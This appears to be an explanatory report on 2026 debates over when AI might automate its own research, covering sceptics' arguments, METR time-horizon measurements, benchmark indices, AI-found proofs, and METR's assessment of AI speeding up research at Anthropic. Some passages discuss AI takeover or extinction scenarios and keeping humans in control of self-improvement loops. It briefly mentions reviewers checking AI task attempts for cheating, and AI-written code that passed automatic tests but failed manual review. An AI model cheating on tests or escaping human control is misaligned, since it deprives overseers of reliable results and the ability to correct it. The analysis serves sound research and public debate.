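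In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. They reject scenarios of sudden takeoff and call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, but they do not claim that progress will ever stop. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have foreseen computers.

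By July 2026 the position had an explicit exception. Narayanan told his audience that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it. The exception makes the view easier to defend but limits its use in the dispute over 2027. The history of electricity can't show that AI will not automate AI research, because power stations never designed better power stations. Narayanan has a separate argument for that claim.

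In a September note about Anthropic's graph of task automation, Narayanan objected that readers were skipping steps. Lifland and colleagues later derived one of their dates from the same graph. Narayanan argues that a company may hand a task to AI without fully automating it, and may automate every task in a process without automating the process itself. Automating the process need not speed up progress, and faster progress would still fall short of recursive self-improvement, let alone an intelligence explosion.

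He expects AI to take over the tasks that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work in between, which is hard to formalize but still essential. In AI research, this might include noticing that a project is addressing the wrong question. The share of tasks that are automated could therefore reach 100% while the speed of progress still depended on people. He cites software companies as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he says they still need people and release new features only moderately faster.

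Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, been slowing down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult the same few models may converge on the same ideas. An AI company might push for productivity instead of progress without noticing, because productivity is visible at once and progress often becomes clear only in retrospect. He suspects it is too early to tell whether companies that rely on AI-led research will suffer from this.

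Even if Lifland and colleagues are right that the lines on Anthropic's graph will keep rising, Narayanan could be right that nothing dramatic will happen when they reach the top. The outcome depends on whether AI can also do the work between the tasks. Narayanan says AI agents still have shortcomings in creativity and judgment when they do open-ended research, but he sets these aside because AI companies might soon overcome them. This leaves a gap in his argument, because if the companies succeed, it is not obvious why people would still do the work between the tasks.

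People might choose to keep the human bottleneck. Narayanan thinks it is good because it keeps people involved enough in the process to stay in control. He would prefer governments to regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement directly rather than limit computing power. He quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. But a voluntary bottleneck lasts only as long as companies and governments keep choosing it, and a company that thinks its rivals are about to automate the last steps will be tempted to do so first.

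### Caution about extraordinary claims

A person can doubt the near-term forecasts without a theory of bottlenecks. Williams begins with how likely the forecasts should seem before anyone looks at the evidence about AI. The forecasts describe the largest and fastest transformation in human history, beginning within a few years. Events like that are extremely rare, and most predictions of them have been wrong, so the evidence for these forecasts has to be very strong.

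Suppose somebody initially gives such a transformation a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the transformation is coming as it is otherwise. That is strong evidence for one report or one set of trend lines to provide, but it should raise their estimate only to about 9%. To reach 50%, they would need evidence about a hundred times as likely if the transformation is coming.

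The weakness of this argument is its starting figure, which depends on how the event is described. A 1% chance seems reasonable, or even generous, for "the greatest upheaval in history will begin by 2030", but far too low for "AI companies will automate one more kind of computer work", which is how a near-term forecaster might describe the tipping point. Both descriptions could fit the same event if Good was right that one leads to the other. The argument from rarity doesn't show whether he was right, so the dispute over the individual steps remains.

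Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". In his account, a responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it plainly does, confidently predict that current methods are about to stop working, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. These conditions exclude much of what critics wrote about AI in the early 2020s. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as Narayanan, among the responsible sceptics.

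He also concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. He thinks responsible sceptics must therefore allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

A government that thinks an intelligence explosion has a 15% chance of happening has a strong reason to prepare, just as people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a serious plan is needed whichever of them is right, although Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

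### Critics of the debate itself

Smith has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. He reports that almost every conversation about AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. He is agnostic about the explosion itself. In a preface to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

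Anyone worried about machines far more capable than people would then have reason to worry under either forecast. Smith is right that some of the safety debate treats a slower path as a safe one. But the date still matters a great deal to the people who have to prepare. Thirteen extra years would give legislatures time to pass and revise laws, and researchers time to learn how to control such systems by practicing on weaker ones. An explosion in 2027 would leave almost no time for either.

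Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, is harsher about the forecasters. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that machines are not trying to take over and won't be anytime soon. He wrote that the claim that machines are superintelligent is not true yet, but is "presumably true eventually". He also complained that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person.

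Even Marcus assumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Most of his essay is about extinction, which would come several steps after the tipping point. A reader could agree with him about extinction and still expect AI to run its own research by 2028.

Marcus doesn't think AI is safe, either. In October, he warned that AI will cost human lives and that neither self-regulation by companies nor the White House's safety frameworks are enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Fox Business). One of his complaints about talk of extinction is that it has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors take it as a sign of how valuable the technology must be.

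The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) takes this suspicion further in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calling recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence in it, in the same month it was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

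A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The redactions are the more serious problem because they prevent outsiders from checking it.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

The June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute covered superforecasters and experts, who as groups may be more representative than individual critics. Both groups thought it 80% likely that AGI would come this century. If it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

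The institute launched its panel in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public website for geopolitical forecasts. These are strong records, but not in forecasting AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had recently done worse than experts.

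The panel gives late dates for AGI even though it expects AI to become good at programming much sooner. The institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster 2028. Both groups thus expect about twenty years to pass between that point and AI that meets the institute's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project expects a far shorter gap, because it thinks AI that good at software will soon speed up its own development.

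Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI must be on sale at a limited cost and outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do one kind of work inside one company, and the public may never see it.

Top-expert-dominating AI is a closer match. It must beat top experts, not just very good professionals, but it doesn't have to be cheap or on the market. If it existed in 2027, a version that met the panel's conditions would probably follow within a few years. Here the two groups do disagree. The median expert's conditional 25% chance of AGI by 2039 works out to 20% overall, while Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel answered months before METR's report, and some of its members may have changed their minds since.

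Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. In 2016, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. A similar survey in 2022 put that date at 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the survey by Grace and colleagues put it at 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 estimate. The 2023 answers also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so researchers as a group did not dismiss even that early date.

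### Which step each view rejects

| Holder | Step of the near-term argument that they reject or doubt | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | Automated research speeds itself up enough to run away | Very rapid progress, but no explosion "anytime soon" |
| Erdil | Better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and data, brings years of progress in months | 10 to 20% chance of an explosion within three years; median of 2040 for full automation |
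| Tadepalli and Reed | AI that excels at AI research soon excels at everything else | Tadepalli: superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Automating research tasks removes the human bottleneck; powerful AI changes the economy within a few years | Transformative effects over decades |
| Williams | No single step; doubts the speed and scale of all of them | Change in the predicted direction, but more gradual |
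| Smith | No single step; doubts that the debate over an explosion is the right one | "Godlike" AI by 2040, with or without an explosion |
| Marcus | Superintelligence is close, and would wipe out humanity | Superintelligence "eventually"; serious harm from AI well before that |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that is very good at software soon matches professionals in every office job | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if AGI comes this century |

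## Task length, benchmark scores and mathematical proofs as indicators

Nobody can directly measure how close AI is to running its own research, so forecasters and critics rely on indirect indicators: the length of the tasks AI can finish, its scores across many tests, and the famous problems it has solved. All of these improved quickly in 2026. They mostly cover work that a computer can check, so the two sides can accept the same results and disagree about what they mean.

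### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR plots against each model's release date. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years of experience on average, to do a set of computer tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful participants' times, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

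An AI model then makes six attempts at each task, with tools for writing and running code. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten to twenty. One way to write it is:

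P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

A two-hour horizon means that the AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

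### The trend so far

From 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for individual models generally fell within the old margins of error. The recent trend, however, came out much steeper. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

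The speed-up was hard to see while it was happening. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Greenblatt (2025) measured a doubling time of about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest test results for public models on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to the tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

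### From a week's work to a year's

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. The best models of spring 2026 had time horizons of roughly 16 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours would take a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, a typical work week, it would take between five and six doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 2,000 | From 40 hours to 2,000 |
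|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 40 months |

A 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to one year in mid-2028 at the current pace, or in early 2030 if growth returned to the old pace.

The essay on METR's January figures predicted such a return. AI companies had made fast gains by spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of computing budgets, so companies could multiply it quickly, but once it takes up a large share it can grow only as fast as the budget. The essay estimated that progress would most likely slow during 2026 or 2027. The doubling time was still 3.6 months in November, so the graph does not yet show a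 slowdown.

Others expect the trend to steepen. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual reason: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Seven doublings then take about 21 months instead of 28. The intervals can never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within that time.

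One of Todd's readers objected that getting good at projects lasting weeks does not make junior programmers able to lead projects lasting years. METR's data don't support the steeper curve either, at least up to March 2025. For models released from 2019 until then, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not show how long a horizon is needed to automate AI research. Starting from 40 hours, the current pace would reach a horizon of one month of human work in about seven months and a ten-year horizon in about 32 months. The essay on the January figures included a guess that horizons of around six months, expected in early 2028, would let AI companies do their research about twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)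 found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but the guess of six months was probably still far too long. A similar guess for the later stages of automation could be too short by just as much, because the remaining work may be the least like METR's tasks.

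### How much weight the graph can bear

By May 2026 METR was warning that its old tasks, the longest of which took people about 30 hours, couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the few it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for such models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

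The tasks METR added in November are long enough to distinguish the newest models, but the times people would need for them are mostly estimates. METR also has evidence that AI can do work of this length from MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with Epoch AI. Agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says current agents can do this for programs that would take people weeks to recreate.

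In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's timings were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace that is about four months of progress, which matters little when deciding between 2027 and 2035 but is a problem when deciding between early and late 2027. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would change the slope of the trend.

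A constant error in the human times shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, whereas an error that grows with task length bends the trend line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for this kind of problem in results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Above that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little real improvement, while the same tenfold gain from 30 minutes to five hours took much more. Forecasts that start from a one-week horizon are well above the range where difficulty barely changes. But a trend line fitted to all the models since 2019 includes some that were passing through that range, and their growth may have been partly an effect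 of the scale.

The people METR times see the code for the first time, like a new hire or a freelancer, while the employee who would otherwise do the job knows it well. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks such an employee might need only a tenth as long for some of the tasks (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Dividing every horizon by ten sets the trend back a little over three doublings, or a year at the current pace. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for this reason. The reanalysis found an error in the other direction. METR leaves out people who tried and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which offsets only a small part of a tenfold gap.

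The required reliability makes a bigger difference. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. With these figures, the formula above gives a b of about 0.53 and implies horizons of 13 minutes at 90% and eight seconds at 99%. The eight-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Still, a company that wants to replace its staff needs far more than 50% reliability. Repeated attempts help with tasks the AI sometimes gets right, but Wiblin points out that they don't help with the third of tasks it never gets right.

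METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If so, requiring more reliability delays the date but doesn't slow the growth. A reader of the essay on the January figures was less sure, and thought the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. A persistent gap between the two rates would mean that AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time was improving much faster than its ability to complete them reliably.

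The most serious caution is that METR built its main task set from software, machine-learning and security work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks is 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than extrapolations from METR's graph suggest. A constant gap of that size would delay the forecast dates by about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

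### One score from many tests

Capabilities indices draw on a wider range of tests. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and models now move between those extremes so fast that no single benchmark shows a long trend. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale.

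The method resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Suppose models A and B take an easy test and score 60% and 95%, while B and C take a hard one and score 5% and 50%. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show how much harder the second test is, and so how far C is ahead of A. The index does this for all models and benchmarks at once, by choosing an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that this formula comes as close as possible to the real scores:

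expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Unlike the hours on METR's graph, points on the index have no meaning outside the index, and a ten-point gain isn't necessarily the same amount of improvement as a ten-point gain two years earlier. "Progress has doubled" means that models now gain points twice as fast.

Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024, when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd places the change in early 2024, before those models came out. If Todd is right, reasoning models can't have caused the speed-up, because it began before they were released.

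Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration in three measures of progress but not in a fourth, WeirdML, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The three are mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and a computer can mark the answers. WeirdML has too little data from before the reasoning models to rule out an acceleration there too. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own tasks, and both missed the organization's standard for an employee.

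### The Mythos jump

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, probably with more tests and more weight on coding and on agents that work unaided. For two years, its Claude models rose along a nearly straight line. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above that line, with about six months' worth of progress in two or three months. One model is too little data to establish the new rate of progress, and Anthropic's estimates were 1.9 or 4.3 times the old rate, depending on which earlier model it chose as the turning point.

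Outsiders who placed Mythos on the public index thought it was about on trend. Another of Todd's readers pointed out that the two seemingly contradictory measurements both came from Anthropic's data. Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos could therefore be a leap for Anthropic but an ordinary step for the industry, since Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may have caught up.

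Todd considered several other explanations. AI may have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should last. AI may also have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the feedback loop had begun, but Todd thought their gains were too small, and Anthropic credited human research. A third possibility is that Mythos was a bigger model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests about five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models perform better, so Anthropic may have brought forward future gains. Todd found a bigger model and a one-off fluke the most plausible explanations.

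The next release seemed to support the idea that the faster rise came from a larger model. Over the following two months, Anthropic improved Mythos into the models it called Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and its index went back to rising at about the old rate, even though its staff were by then using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin concluded in July that progress would probably jump whenever a company trained a new largest model and then return to its earlier pace. He also warned that two data points two months apart couldn't settle the question, and that a faster pace in Anthropic's next release would be very significant.

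METR's November report covered a longer period. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The later year includes the Mythos jump, so the larger model explains some of the acceleration. It also includes the summer, when growth had seemed to return to normal. Readers can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of faster research using the public curve alone, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR used to do so.

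### Mathematical proofs

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. The model showed that some arrangements have more of these pairs than his conjecture allows.

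Wiblin's account of how it did so bears on the common claim that AI only remixes what it has read. The model was an ordinary one, with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them until all but one had failed, and kept at the last one until it succeeded. Every ingredient was already in the published literature, but one technique came from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. Few had tried to disprove the conjecture, since they thought it was true.

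The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued in September that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked (Gebru and Bender 2026, *「超知能」近づく？*, in Japanese). If novelty requires new tools, they have a point about the unit distance result, but few human proofs would meet that standard. Mathematicians usually give credit for seeing that a known tool solves a problem nobody had thought to use it on, and so do AI researchers.

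The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, made with AI, is harder to play down. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Nearly everyone believed it, and many of the best mathematicians of the past century and a half tried to prove it, so neglect can't explain their failure. Forecasters can no longer safely base a late date for the tipping point on the claim that AI can't produce an important result that people have looked for and missed.

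Mathematics may still be a special case, because a computer can easily verify a proof written in a formal language. In training, the company can reward a model for thousands of correct proofs without paying anyone to read them. Later, the model can attempt a hard problem a thousand times and need only one correct proof. Wiblin notes that METR and others have found that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is the density of feedback, meaning how often and how clearly a model learns whether it is making progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work with poor feedback.

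AI research falls somewhere in between. Patel is right that small experiments give quick results, but testing whether an idea works in the largest models may occupy much of a company's chips for weeks, so the company doesn't have the computing time for 999 failures. Ord's doubt about whether AI can ask good questions also remains, because Erdős and Riemann had already posed these two questions.

A time horizon is based on a model's success rate across many tasks of similar length, so a single famous proof doesn't establish one, even for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, on which people spent lifetimes without success. Estimating a horizon from such proofs would require counting the problems of comparable difficulty on which the same models failed, and company announcements rarely list those. The proofs therefore don't by themselves indicate when a tipping point will come. They should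 change the forecasts of people who thought originality was the obstacle much more than those of people who, like Erdil, expect shortages of chips and real-world data to slow AI down.

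## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Task lengths, index scores and proofs show what AI can do with a problem someone gives it. To find out whether AI speeds up its own development, researchers need access to a company that builds it, so they can measure how much the pace of progress has changed and how much of that change comes from AI. METR tried this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026. Its estimate changed more forecasts than anything else published late that year, although outsiders can check only part of it.

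### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how good they were.

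The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), reports that the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then. METR estimates that the score is now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

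The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa notes that the interval leaves out the choice of models. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give ratios from 1.1, which would leave almost no speed-up to explain, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When the team included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, so part of the rise may be a return to normal.

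The unreleased models are evidence of a real acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that they rule out a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it, because the steeper line continues through them. The public models alone would be consistent with such a jump. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Most of the team agreed with the overall estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. They based this judgment partly on evidence that is not public.

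METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

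AI still mostly helped people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

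Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa, and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." METR said in its report that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

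There is still some reason to trust the team's judgment, because Mowshowitz says its members had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the 80% figure is a subjective guess, and the evidence for it is largely hidden. Forecasters need that figure more than any other, because an acceleration caused by hiring would be little evidence of a feedback loop. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The evidence for that finding is hidden too, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

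### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling labor

Cotra inferred from the doubled pace that AI had made Anthropic's researchers four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast by now. A general form of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the weight given to each input.

Call the share of progress that used to come from better algorithms *s*, and suppose algorithms now improve *A* times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate:

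overall speed = s × A + (1 − s)

For an overall speed of 2, this gives Cotra's values of A: 3 when s is a half, and 2.5 when s is two-thirds.

The Cobb-Douglas function, now with adjustable weights, links A to labor and experiment compute:

A = L^α × C^(1 − α)

L is the labor uplift, C is experiment compute relative to its old trend, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters. If experiment compute stays on trend, C is 1 and L has to be A^(1/α). Cotra's equal weights correspond to an α of ½, so the required uplift is the square of A.

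Ryan Greenblatt uses slightly different numbers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He sets α at 0.55 and credits algorithms with two-thirds of progress, so doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. He considers values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the answer varies a lot over that range:

| Weight of labor (α) | Uplift needed if algorithms supply half of progress | Uplift needed if they supply two-thirds |
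|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

These are the uplifts needed at the moment progress doubles. Sustaining the new pace takes more, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Leaving computing power aside, suppose a company used to increase its research staff by half each year, and this just made up for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithms now make two and a half years' progress in one, ideas become 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8, times harder to find that year, while the staff still grows by a factor of only 1.5. AI has to make up the remaining factor of 1.8, which raises the required uplift from 5.3 to nearly 10, close to Cotra's figure.

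Anthropic used to give a far higher estimate of the uplift needed to double overall progress. When it described Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said this would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff were then reporting an uplift of about four, so the requirement would have been about 40. In the table, only the combination least favorable to labor comes close to 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate and noted that the AI Futures Project's model implied about eight. If METR is right that progress had doubled by October, Anthropic's April estimate was too high, unless its staff's uplift really rose tenfold in six months.

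### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much AI helps them, and their estimates have risen steeply. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median of 4x for Mythos Preview. By October, employees answering informal Slack polls with emoji reactions estimated that the best internal model sped up their work by about 12x on average.

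The last figure is close to the 10 that the derivation suggests, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the polls asked different groups different questions, and the reported figures mix medians and means. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

People can also mean different things by being four times as productive. Redwood Research distinguishes these:

- *Serial uplift*: AI is worth as much as having everyone do everything faster by that factor, including thinking, meetings and writing. The derivation above needs this kind.
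- *Parallel uplift*: AI is worth as much as having that many times more staff. This is worth less than a serial uplift of the same size.
- *Speed on current work*: last week's work would have taken that much longer without AI.

People's reports of how much AI speeds up their current work tend to exceed serial uplift, because AI changes which work they choose to do. Say a researcher has AI build a chart viewer in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The researcher can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, even if nobody would have thought the viewer worth ten hours. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the speed of people's work and its value to their team or its leaders. It also noted that a measure of speed may miss some real gains, so such measures don't always overstate AI's benefit.

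In spring 2026 Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's serial uplift was about 1.55, and thought informed employees who had considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. In his formula, an uplift of 1.55 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Either the uplift rose very fast over the next six months, his guess was much too low, or METR's estimate for October is too high.

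### Trials that timed people

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That summer, METR found that code AI wrote on its own for tasks from this trial often passed automatic tests but rarely passed a manual review.

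Critics still cite the trial, but the models in it are long out of date. In February 2026 METR described a follow-up with newer models, in which AI did speed up developers, but the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help a lot with that work, so the measured speedup was probably too small. Many developers also ran several AI agents on different tasks at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took.

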